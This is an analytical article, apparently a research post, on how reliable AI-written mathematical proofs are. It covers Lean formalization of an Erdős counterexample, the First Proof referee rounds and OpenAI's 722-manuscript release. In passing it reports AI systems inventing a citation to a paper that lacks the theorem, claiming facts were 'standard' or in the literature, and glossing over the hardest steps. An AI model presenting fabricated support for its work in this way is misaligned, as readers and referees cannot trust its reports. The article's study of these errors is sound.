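Removing the last two assumptions looked much harder. Buzzard says the proof of the number theory behind the counterexample is more than 100 pages long. He and Richard Hill had run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025. A year later, the formalization of the local part was nearly finished, but the global part had "seemed like a fantasy".

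On June 26, 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formalization that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He had steered Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks. Mathlib had 2.3 million lines after nine years. Buzzard compiled the code in a sandbox and found that it proved hard theorems of global class field theory. He described the code as sometimes decent and sometimes "horrible".

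Readers have less to check in this version than in the conditional ones, despite its size. To trust Logical Intelligence's result, a reader has to confirm that the code correctly defines unramified extensions, Galois groups and the number of relations, because the two assumptions mention all of these. In Alexeev's version, these concepts appear only inside the proof. Even if Sol had defined one of them wrongly, the final theorem would be true as long as the proof passed the formal check. The reader needs to understand only the theorem's statement, which is about finite sets of points in the plane.

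Even that statement is easy to get wrong. Morrison's Lean version of the problem specifies the Euclidean plane, because Mathlib's default distance between two pairs of real numbers is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Under that distance, the theorem is trivial. If half of the n points lie on a vertical segment of length 1 and the other half lie on a parallel segment one unit to the right, every point on one segment is at distance 1 from every point on the other, which gives n²/4 pairs.

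### How much of the difference is missing theory

| Formal proof | Lines of Lean | Theorems assumed | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grothendieck counterexample (Fable) | 1,076 | None | About four hours |
| Erdős counterexample (Theo) | 14,831 | Two | $2,481 at API prices |
| Erdős counterexample (Aleph Prover) | 33,087 | Two | Within a week |
| Erdős counterexample (Sol) | 1.2 million | None | Three weeks |

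The complete proof of the Erdős counterexample is about 1,100 times as long as the Grothendieck one. The conditional versions suggest how much of the difference is due to missing theory, since they contain OpenAI's new argument but not proofs of the two theorems they assume. Between 97% and 99% of the roughly 1.2 million extra lines appear only in the complete version.

The new argument is also much longer than the Grothendieck counterexample. By Aleph Prover's line count, the conditional Erdős proof is 31 times as long as the Grothendieck proof, and the complete Erdős proof is 36 times as long as the conditional one, which together account for the factor of 1,100. By Theo's count, the factors are 14 and 81. So even if Mathlib had contained both assumed theorems, the Erdős formalization would probably have been at least ten times as long as the Grothendieck one.

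Some of that remaining length also comes from proving theory that the library lacks. Aleph Prover began with about 30 assumptions. It later proved some of them, and those proofs count towards its 33,087 lines. It could import others from a separate Lean project on the prime number theorem. In this respect, the conditional versions make the new argument look longer than it is.

But line counts also depend on who writes the code. Aleph Prover used more than twice as many lines as Theo to prove the same theorem from the same assumptions. Sol's proof is half as long as Mathlib, while the theory missing from Mathlib fills a hundred or so pages on paper. A more concise author might have needed far fewer lines. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 1.2 million lines are for class field theory.

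Another formalization is a better test because it keeps much of the construction but leaves out the class field towers. Levent Alpöge found a one-page disproof of the conjecture in the form Erdős wrote in 1946, with an upper bound of n^(1 + C/log log n) for some fixed C. The argument also uses number fields and keeps one complex coordinate, but it builds the fields by adding i and the square roots of suitable primes. The integers in these fields do become thinly spread, so the argument doesn't gain a fixed power of n, though it still beats Erdős's bound for every C. According to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* (2026), AI systems from Anthropic, Harmonic and OpenAI formalized the disproof in one working day, on June 11, with no extra axioms.

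The difference between one day and three weeks is what we would expect if class field theory accounts for most of the effort. The comparison is imperfect because Alpöge's theorem is weaker and different AI systems did the work. Still, together with the conditional versions, it makes theory missing from the library the most plausible explanation for most of the 1.2 million lines.

Much of that work added little assurance about OpenAI's argument. By the end of May, Lean had already checked the new reasoning, and the two remaining assumptions were established theorems that mathematicians had compared with the literature. Lean could check the reasoning this way because Aleph Prover could state the missing theorems in Lean, which was not possible for the Riemannian geometry problem that Yuan and colleagues set aside.

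### A false claim that Buzzard missed

Formalization confirmed both counterexamples, so neither illustrates a flaw that experts had overlooked. Buzzard encountered such a flaw in the week before the Grothendieck counterexample arrived. He wanted the theory of finite flat group schemes in Lean for his project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave some classic papers to Fable and ChatGPT, had them write an exposition in ordinary mathematical language, and read through the result. The day before a workshop in July, he passed it to the company Logos Research, which was building a formalization tool.

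On the first day of the workshop, Logos reported that one of the claims was false and that its tool had an explicit counterexample. Buzzard looked and agreed. The AI models had described a standard construction incorrectly, and he had not noticed. He corrected the text.

As he remarks in his Xena Project post, the tool proved that the claim was wrong, rather than just failing to follow the argument. This difference is especially useful where Mathlib has little relevant material. An AI prover may get stuck there because the claim is false, a lemma is missing or the prover is weak, whereas a checked counterexample shows that the claim is false.

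The episode shows that a specialist can read AI-written mathematics in his own field and miss a false statement that a formalization tool then catches. It also happened in a part of algebra that Buzzard was still trying to get into Lean, so thin coverage does not always keep a tool from finding a mistake. But it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many claims Buzzard read correctly or how many errors both he and the tool missed. He may also have read less carefully than a referee would, because he knew that formalization was the next step. The text was also an exposition of known theory, where a wrong description of a standard construction is easy to fix. A false step in a new proof can be much harder to repair, or impossible to repair if the theorem itself is false.

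## AI proofs judged by expert referees in First Proof

Readers of an unformalized proof have to find its flaws themselves, and Buzzard's experience shows that a specialist can miss one. First Proof offers more systematic evidence. In this project, academic mathematicians test AI systems on research questions whose answers have been found but not yet published. In June 2026 the organizers released expert referees' reports on 39 AI-written solutions.

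### A first round without referees

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research. The fields included algebraic combinatorics, algebraic topology, symplectic geometry, stochastic analysis, representation theory and numerical linear algebra. Most came from lemmas in larger works, and each question had a human proof of roughly five pages or less. The team posted the questions in February 2026, let anyone try them for about a week, and released its own answers on February 13.

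The solutions were discussed online but not formally graded. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers soon found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. The Sociable, a news site, reports that in the organizers' own tests, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, and two of the proofs held up under expert review.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems and shared the results on February 14. OpenAI initially believed that its solution to problem 2, in representation theory, was likely correct. By February 20, after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, it had concluded that the solution was incorrect, though it still gave five others a high chance of being right. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722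 manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). For problem 2, readers had the advantage of a correct answer that had just come out.

### How the second round worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. Nature called it the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The organizers chose ten new problems, each from a different field. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which an outside expert checked. The problem writers also tried the problems on several AI models with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of the final ten.

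The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses from academic teams, which are programs that call public AI models many times to plan, write and check a proof. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and UCLA's Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from returning a solution to one problem, leaving 39 solutions in total.

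Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could rate it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organizers told referees who found an error to ask for minor revisions if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the fix, and for major revisions otherwise. Referees were to reject solutions whose strategy was not clearly salvageable. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The organizers combined the referees' recommendations into one decision per solution.

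| Field of the problem | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrete geometry | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrete probability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Metric geometry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Stochastic partial differential equations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lattice theory | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combinatorial topology | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
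| Matroids and tropical geometry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **All** | **5** | **12** | **3** | **19** |

The organizers counted the top two ratings as passing, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Most of the 12 that needed minor revisions had problems with citations or writing, not with the mathematics. All three passing solutions in discrete geometry, for example, closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without properly crediting him.

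At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, so not every rejection was of a wrong proof presented as correct. Nine of the rejected solutions came from Momus, whose developers reported that technical faults had corrupted some of its runs.

### Errors at the hardest step

The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions handled routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some attributed a key fact to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain it. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes research-level AI proofs as "locally convincing yet globally incomplete".

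ChatGPT's solution in metric geometry was an extreme case. It attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper does not contain this theorem, which was essentially the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove.

A full formalization of this solution would have failed, because nobody had a proof of the quoted theorem. But a conditional formalization could have passed under Theo's policy of proving what a paper proves and assuming what it cites. The invented theorem would have become a hypothesis, and the kernel would have accepted the short deduction from it. Only someone who compared the hypothesis with Guth's paper, as the referees did, would have noticed the problem.

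ChatGPT made a less obvious mistake with the stochastic equation. It had to show that a random process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning one that does not change over time. It cited a result as if it held from every starting point, but the result holds only from almost every starting point. The exceptions have probability zero under the known invariant distribution, but a second invariant distribution could be concentrated entirely on them, so the weaker result does not rule one out. The organizers thought a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error.

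Whether Lean would catch this mistake depends on the library. If the library contains the cited result with its "almost every" condition, Lean will reject a proof that uses it for every starting point. If the result is missing, the AI system has to assume it and may wrongly assume it for every starting point, in which case Lean's kernel would accept the proof. An AI system can also supply a wrong definition without Lean detecting it. Momus invented a definition of proper proximality, the property that the von Neumann algebra problem was about, and a valid formal proof using that definition would have been about a different property.

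Other errors would have been easier to expose with Lean. The UCLA solution in discrete probability relied on a lemma to which the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. The Momus solution in metric geometry included two inequalities that cannot hold at all scales, because enlarging both shapes by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵.

### Where referees disagreed

The referees disagreed most clearly over ProofCouncil's solution in matroid theory. Some wanted to reject it and others wanted major revisions, but they agreed that its flaw was a false claim that a crucial fact was in the literature. They thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and the organizers rejected the solution. In computability theory, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, but both considered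 the mathematics correct.

The editorial summaries describe no case in which one referee approved a proof and another found a fatal error in it. However, the referees worked at the same meeting and could ask one another clarifying questions about the mathematics, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

They also had an easier job than most journal referees. They knew the right answers, so they could quickly dismiss two attempted proofs of false statements. The solutions were also short, at most 12 pages each, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs. Even so, one referee wrote that the technical arguments in a passing lattice theory solution were "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

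### Error rate and detection rate

A field's error rate is the share of its proofs that contain a serious flaw. The detection rate is the share of those flawed proofs that referees catch. If referees never reject a correct proof, the share of proofs they reject is

error rate × detection rate.

Referees' decisions alone don't show how many flawed proofs they accepted. Suppose that referees read 100 AI proofs in each of two fields and reject 20 in each. If 20 proofs in the first field are flawed and the referees catch them all, none of the 80 accepted proofs is wrong. If 40 in the second field are flawed and they catch half, 20 of the 80 accepted proofs are wrong.

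In the second round, referees found serious flaws or gaps in 22 of the 39 solutions. This gives at best a lower bound on the error rate, because any of the other 17 solutions counts as correct if every referee missed a flaw in it.

Comparing referees with one another solves only part of this problem. Suppose one referee finds ten errors and another finds eight, four of which the first also found. If they worked independently and all errors were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, including six that neither found. But some errors are harder to find than others. Two specialists may both accept a false claim because people in their field generally believe it, and comparing their reports would not reveal the error. The estimate is also unreliable if the referees talk to each other.

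An AI checker could find errors that all the referees missed, but it gets no credit for them if its developers treat the referees' reports as complete. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker on 16 of the second-round solutions. The checker rewrites a proof in ordinary language as a series of small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks each module separately. In a single run it found 66% of the 24 errors in the referees' reports. About 77% of the errors it flagged matched one of these, and the benchmark counts the rest as false alarms, even if any of them were real errors that the referees overlooked. Another benchmark in the paper, which uses 100 arXiv papers whose authors later corrected mistakes, does allow for overlooked errors.

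Referees miss some errors in human mathematics. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. This check can't establish what share of errors referees miss, because nobody knows how many the AI missed too.

### Whether errors follow library coverage

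First Proof did not test the premise that flaws concentrate where library coverage is thin, though some of the second-round results appear to fit it. Browning and colleagues had formalized most of the *Annals* statements in combinatorics, but few in differential geometry or partial differential equations. In First Proof, three of the four algebraic combinatorics solutions passed, compared with none in metric geometry and one for the stochastic equation.

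Other results do not fit. The discrete probability problem is about a weighted sum of independent coin tosses, which takes very little theory to state, yet referees rejected three of its four solutions. Each field had only one problem, so an unusually hard or easy problem could produce any of these differences. All four solutions in combinatorial topology passed, for instance, but the mathematicians who posed that problem had needed only a few hours to find a counterexample. Three of the four systems also relied mainly on the same model, so their failures are not independent. Even a clear pattern in the rejections could come from differences in how often the systems made errors, how often referees caught them, or both.

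First Proof held a third round in October, and its results show how quickly error rates change. Referees scored each solution's correctness from −1 to 1, so a system could lose points for a wrong proof but scored zero for a blank. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, each two more than in the second round. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, solved three and declined to submit five. Its error rate was therefore two in five among the proofs it submitted, and its success rate was three in ten over the whole test. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the second and third rounds used different problems and scoring rules, so their results should not be pooled.

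### What formalizing the accepted solutions would add

None of the 17 solutions that passed the second round appears to have a published formalization. The organizers released the solutions, referee reports, logs and source code, but no formal proofs. Formalizing the solutions would check them without relying on the referees' judgment, and any serious error it exposed would be one that every referee had missed.

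Whoever did this would need to record each place where the formal proof departs from the original, since silently repairing an error would hide what the exercise was meant to find. Seventeen solutions are also a small sample. If 16% of such accepted proofs were flawed, a random sample of 17 would contain no flawed proof about 5% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because several accepted solutions to the same problem use similar arguments.

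For some problems, it is unclear what the formal statement should be. The algebraic combinatorics problem asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a natural collection of objects that each number counts. The three accepted solutions each gave a different answer. A formal version that asked only for a collection of the right size would be trivial, since for any such number c, the integers from 1 to c are a collection of size c. Lean could check that each proposed formula is correct, but a mathematician would still have to judge whether it is a worthwhile answer.

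The order in which people formalize solutions could also distort a comparison of referees between fields. People would probably start with the solutions that need the least new theory, as Browning and colleagues did with the *Annals* theorems. Referees in fields that formal libraries cover well might then appear the least reliable, only because their mistakes would be found first. A fair comparison would also require formalizing accepted solutions from thinly covered fields, along with any supporting theory they need. The second round could not contribute to the comparison for metric geometry, matroids or von Neumann algebras, because no solution in those fields passed.

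## Errors and Lean coverage in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

First Proof's 39 solutions were too few to compare error rates between fields. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is far larger, and a little under half of its 722 manuscripts come with Lean code. Within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. This pattern is consistent with flaws being more common where proofs are not formally checked, but it would also occur fairly often by chance, and several features of the release could also produce it.

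### What OpenAI released

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each on one problem or a group of related ones. In the family on the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, one paper proves the conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. Others prove hardness results for particular problems, such as Max-Cut and Vertex Cover.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. The company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind to check.

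Many of the papers depend on others in the release. One 62-page paper is about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the question of whether any algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a rational solution. The paper uses two other new results from the release, and an error in either could invalidate its proof.

OpenAI's October 6 announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. The repository's introductory file warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers closest to theoretical computer science.

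### Three figures for the share with Lean code

At least three figures are in circulation for the share of the release with Lean code, and they measure different things. Leech and colleagues give 42%, Buzzard gives about 45% in his November post on Xena, and *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, gives about a third.

| Source | Date (2026) | Share | Out of | What counts |
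|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leech and colleagues | October 10 | 42% | 372 problems | A complete Lean certificate |
| Quanta Magazine | November 11 | About a third | "Hundreds of results" | A formal proof |
| Xena | November 12 | About 45% | 722 papers | Some Lean code |

Leech and colleagues do not state their denominator, but their other percentages are of the 372 problems. If this one is too, about 156 problems had a complete certificate. Buzzard's figure comes to about 325 papers. The two figures are compatible because a family with five papers counts once in the first and up to five times in the second. Buzzard also counts papers with only partial Lean code, and OpenAI had another month to add formalizations.

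### Lean code that omits the main theorem

A paper can have Lean code even though Lean has not checked its main theorem. Buzzard writes that OpenAI's release has 290 theorems with Lean code, and that in around 38 of these cases (about 13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. He adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. His impression is that the company published whatever it had while some formalizations were still incomplete.

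Buzzard's example is a paper on Lech's conjecture, which has been open in commutative algebra since 1960. It concerns the multiplicity of a local ring, a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point. The conjecture is that if a local ring S is a flat extension of a local ring R, then the multiplicity of R is at most that of S. OpenAI's paper claims to prove this with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. However, the main statement in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", but a reader who saw the Lean code listed beside the paper could easily think it proves the whole conjecture.

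The statement is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator. Comparator does not take the paper as input, so if the challenge is Corollary 5.4, a proof of Corollary 5.4 passes.

Excluding these 38 cases leaves 252 of the 290 theorems. If each belongs to a different paper, Lean has checked the main theorem of 35% of the 722 papers. This is close to Quanta's "about a third", though Quanta does not explain its figure. Some Lean code exists for 325 papers, which is more than the 290 theorems, perhaps because several papers can share one package. Subtracting the 38 from 325 leaves 287 papers, or 40%. Lean therefore probably covers the main theorem in 35% to 40% of the papers.

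Even this assumes that the remaining formal statements match the papers. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that they do. A month later, Buzzard said that people had still not run the necessary tests for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures.

### Lean code by field

None of the three published figures is broken down by field. Fortnow's catalogue shows how the part of the release that it covers divides up:

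| Field | Families | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 73 |
| Combinatorics | 37 | 50 |
| Selected results in logic, quantum computing, probability and other fields | 26 | 65 |
| Everything else in the release | 269 | 534 |

The catalogue marks a family with a badge if the repository contains a formalization for it. Counting badges would overstate coverage, because each badge applies to a whole family. For example, the Unique Games family has a badge, but a reader cannot tell from the badge whether Lean has checked the family's separate paper on Vertex Cover.

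The status of some individual results is clearer, and they come from very different fields.

| Result | Field | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Theoretical computer science | In the repository |
| Zero-free strip for the zeta function | Number theory | Main theorem |
| Donaldson's tamed-to-compatible conjecture | Symplectic geometry | Main result |
| Lech's conjecture | Commutative algebra | A corollary only |
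| Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds | Algebraic geometry | None; paper withdrawn |

In number theory, OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a partial result that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded in November. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

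Symplectic geometry is a less likely place to find Lean code because it studies spaces that carry a particular kind of differential form, and in June Mathlib still lacked the global theory of differential forms. OpenAI's model presumably had to write some of the definitions itself. Five results are too few to give a coverage rate for any field, but they show that a subject can have Lean code despite a gap in Mathlib.

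### A sign error and three withdrawals

The three papers that OpenAI withdrew concern questions related to the Hodge conjecture, which is about shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. The conjecture predicts that certain classes of such a shape, identified using topology and calculus, come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Mathematicians call classes that come from these smaller shapes algebraic.

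One of the withdrawn papers claimed to prove that Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds are algebraic. An abelian eightfold is an eight-dimensional relative of an elliptic curve. André Weil singled out these classes in the 1970s as a hard test of the Hodge conjecture, because the standard methods for showing that a class is algebraic do not work for them.

According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI traced all three withdrawals to one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A sign error can invalidate a proof because many proofs rely on two quantities cancelling, and if one has the wrong sign, they add up instead.

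A full formalization would have exposed the mistake, but it would have taken a lot of work. Mathlib does not define the cycle class map, which links the smaller shapes to their classes, and just stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes over 10,000 lines of new code. The error is therefore a good example of the worry about libraries, because it was serious and in a field that Mathlib covers poorly.

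It fits less well in another respect, because the error was found quickly. If a reader spotted it, ordinary reading caught the error within a day in a field with little Lean coverage. If OpenAI's model found it while trying to formalize the paper, the episode is a success for formal checking, even though no Lean code ever appeared.

### The 14 revised manuscripts

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), reports that the changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an update to one outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company corrects errors where it can and withdraws a paper if it cannot repair it. The three withdrawals therefore cover only errors that OpenAI could not quickly fix. Mathematical errors cannot be counted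 from the 14 revisions, because the changes include the citation update.

金融界 does not sort the 14 revisions by field or by whether the paper has Lean code. If they fell at random, about six would be in papers with Lean code. Only a lopsided split would be strong evidence that revisions and Lean coverage are related. By chance alone, ten or more would be in papers without Lean code 17% of the time, and thirteen or more 0.3% of the time.

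A paper with Lean code can also need a correction that casts no doubt on the Lean check, as happened in the family on Donaldson's conjecture. Donaldson considered four-dimensional spaces with a symplectic form and an almost complex structure, which is a rule for multiplying directions by the imaginary unit. He asked whether, if the form "tames" the structure, another symplectic form must meet the stronger condition of being compatible with it. OpenAI had Lean code for its main result on this question, but the correction was to an additional, stronger result.

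Whether this case counts for or against Lean depends on whether the tally is of papers or of individual statements. A tally of papers would record an error in a paper with Lean code, even though the theorem Lean had checked did not change. A useful tally has to record whether Lean checked the particular statement that was wrong.

### Later corrections

Weeks later, on November 12, Buzzard still counted three withdrawals. That number may reflect how many people had read the papers more than how many errors remained.

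OSVerify, an AI system that referees mathematical papers, found far more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which presents the system, reports that it found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claim progress on central problems, including the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and unit distances in the plane. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision.

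At least some of the eleven probably belong to the October release, which has a family on planar unit distances. Together, the withdrawals and the first 14 revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. If OSVerify's eleven papers were a random sample of the release, finding a mistake of this kind in all eleven would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 76% of the papers contain one. The sample was not random, and a paper on a central problem may be longer and harder than most. But the gap between 2.4% and eleven out of eleven is too large for the choice of papers alone to explain, so OpenAI's early revisions almost certainly reflect only a small part of the errors.

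*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes two AI-assisted proofs from outside OpenAI that had passed many AI reviews. The first concerned a conjecture in representation theory that Joel Kamnitzer had presented at the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians. OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify then found another that invalidated the proof. The second proof concerned the Manin constant conjecture about elliptic curves. Twelve rounds of checks with Anthropic and OpenAI models had missed an error that affected three places in the draft. Similar models may share blind spots, so repeated clean reviews from them are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent reviews.

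These findings come from the people who built OSVerify, who have an interest in showing what it can do. They also don't say which of the eleven preprints had Lean code. The survival of the preprints' conclusions despite the mistakes would be a more encouraging sign for the unformalized papers if Lean had checked the main theorem in only a few of the eleven, since it would be expected if Lean had checked most of them.

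In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the families for new techniques that other mathematicians could reuse. Xie also corrected some statements, hypotheses and counts, but did not try to certify the proofs.

### How much the withdrawals show

The evidential weight of the withdrawals can be put as a comparison between two hypotheses. On the first, serious errors occur only in papers without Lean code. On the second, they are spread over the release at random. The first predicts with certainty that a withdrawn paper has no Lean code. The second gives this a probability of about 55%, because about 55% of the papers have none. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, is

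1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8.

Someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses should end up about 65% confident in the first. No rival to the random hypothesis could get more support from this observation, because none can assign it a probability above 100%.

The three withdrawals count as one observation because they all result from the same error. Two of the papers failed only because they used a construction that contained the error in the first. Treating the withdrawals as three separate observations would raise the ratio to 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 6, and the same person would reach 86%.

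If papers whose Lean code omits the main theorem also count as unchecked, 60% to 65% of the release is unchecked, and the ratio falls further, to between 1.5 and 1.7.

The worry about libraries is that flaws are more common, or harder to see, in fields that Mathlib covers poorly, and neither hypothesis quite captures this. Many papers without Lean code are presumably in well-covered fields, where OpenAI had not yet formalized them. An error in one of those papers would support the first hypothesis but would not support the worry about libraries. The sign error was in a thinly covered field, but nobody can say how surprising that is without a breakdown of the 722 papers by how well Mathlib covers their fields.

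### Errors that disappear before release

Writing Lean code for a proof can change the paper, because an AI system gets stuck when it tries to formalize a false step, and someone can then correct the manuscript before publishing it. The calculation doesn't account for this effect, since it treats the code as an addition to a finished paper.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) shows the kind of error that formalizing older work can uncover. The theorem says that a certain test is reliable, and it underlies a well-known result on what a verifier can learn by questioning provers who share quantum entanglement. As printed, it requires a sampling parameter k to be at least md, where m and d are two other parameters of the test, but a later step in the proof needs k to be at least 400md. The cause was a typographical error, and the theorem's conclusion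 holds under the corrected condition. The correction is visible because the proof was published before it was formalized. If the formalization had come first, the right condition would have appeared in print and readers would not have known about the error.

Quanta Magazine reports that while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

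If OpenAI's drafts were equally error-prone in every field, and formalization removed the errors from the theorems it reached, then every serious error in a main theorem that surfaced after the release would be in an unchecked paper. The same could be true if errors were concentrated in poorly covered fields, so the withdrawals don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because, if errors were evenly spread in the drafts, formal checking is as useful in combinatorics as in algebraic geometry, and is just missing more often from one of them. A record of the mistakes that OpenAI's model corrected during formalization, sorted by field, would help to settle the question.

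Failed formalizations may also have affected which papers OpenAI published. It published results on only 372 of about 4,000 problems. If it held back any proofs because Lean exposed a flaw in them, the published papers with Lean code were filtered for errors in a way that the papers without it were not.

### Who reads which papers

The ratio of 1.8 also depends on the assumption that readers look equally hard for errors in both groups of papers. A mathematician who has read OpenAI's warning has good reason to skip the papers that Lean has checked, and may well look for errors only in the others.

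If an error in a paper without Lean code is twice as likely to be found as one in a paper with it, 71% of the errors found will be in papers without code, even when errors are spread evenly, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.4. But if the papers with Lean code are the famous ones and attract twice as much attention, only 38% of the errors found would be in papers without code. The ratio would then rise to 2.6, though either ratio would be too weak to persuade anyone not already inclined to agree.

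The attention a result receives affects whether it is formalized in Lean, as well as how closely people search it for errors. OpenAI formalized its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and its result on the zeta function, two of the most prominent in the release. The zeta result did not come from the company's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the average of three hours. A company that spends more on its best-known results will tend to check them more carefully and formalize them sooner, whatever their field. That extra care could partly explain a low error rate among formalized papers. A low Lean share in some field might mean only that the field had few famous problems on the list.

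Someone could remove much of this bias by drawing papers at random from the formalized and unformalized groups in each field and giving them all to the same checker. OSVerify might be suitable if experts confirmed its findings without knowing which papers had Lean code.

### The August release

OpenAI had published a smaller set of results on August 1. *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* has ten chapters, on subjects from coding theory and extremal combinatorics to operator algebras and quantum information. An internal version of the Astra model found the arguments, according to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The total cost was roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for Sol. Humans then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model formalized the results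 afterwards, so the question of which papers to formalize does not arise for this set.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the proofs that outside readers had made by late August. The assessments contain no surviving confirmed error in a principal result, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that they vary in depth and that three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each. The public repository lists no uses of "sorry" in the principal formal results for any chapter.

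A clean record for ten results is weak evidence that the Lean check made them safer. If each had the same chance of withdrawal as an October manuscript, 3 in 722, there would be a 96% chance that none of the ten would be withdrawn. If early revisions are counted as well as withdrawals, the chance that all ten would avoid both is still 79%.

One reviewer did report an error, in the chapter on quantum parallel repetition. This is about a game that players who share entanglement play n times at once, and the aim is to bound their chance of winning every round. A lemma in the proof chooses a set D of rounds step by step. Its condition is that, given that the players win every round in D, their average probability of losing one of the other rounds is greater than some number δ:

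(1 / (n − |D|)) · Σ P(lose round i | win all of D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the rounds outside D. In an argument of this kind, the condition guarantees that there is another round the players lose with probability above δ. Adding that round to D multiplies their chance of winning all of D by less than 1 − δ, and repeating the step drives it down.

OpenAI's manuscript stated the condition correctly, marking losing with a bar over the symbol for winning. The software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer's copy gave the probability of winning instead of losing. The argument fails under the miscopied condition, because players who always win would satisfy it and their chance of winning would never fall. The revised audit withdrew the reviewer's objection.

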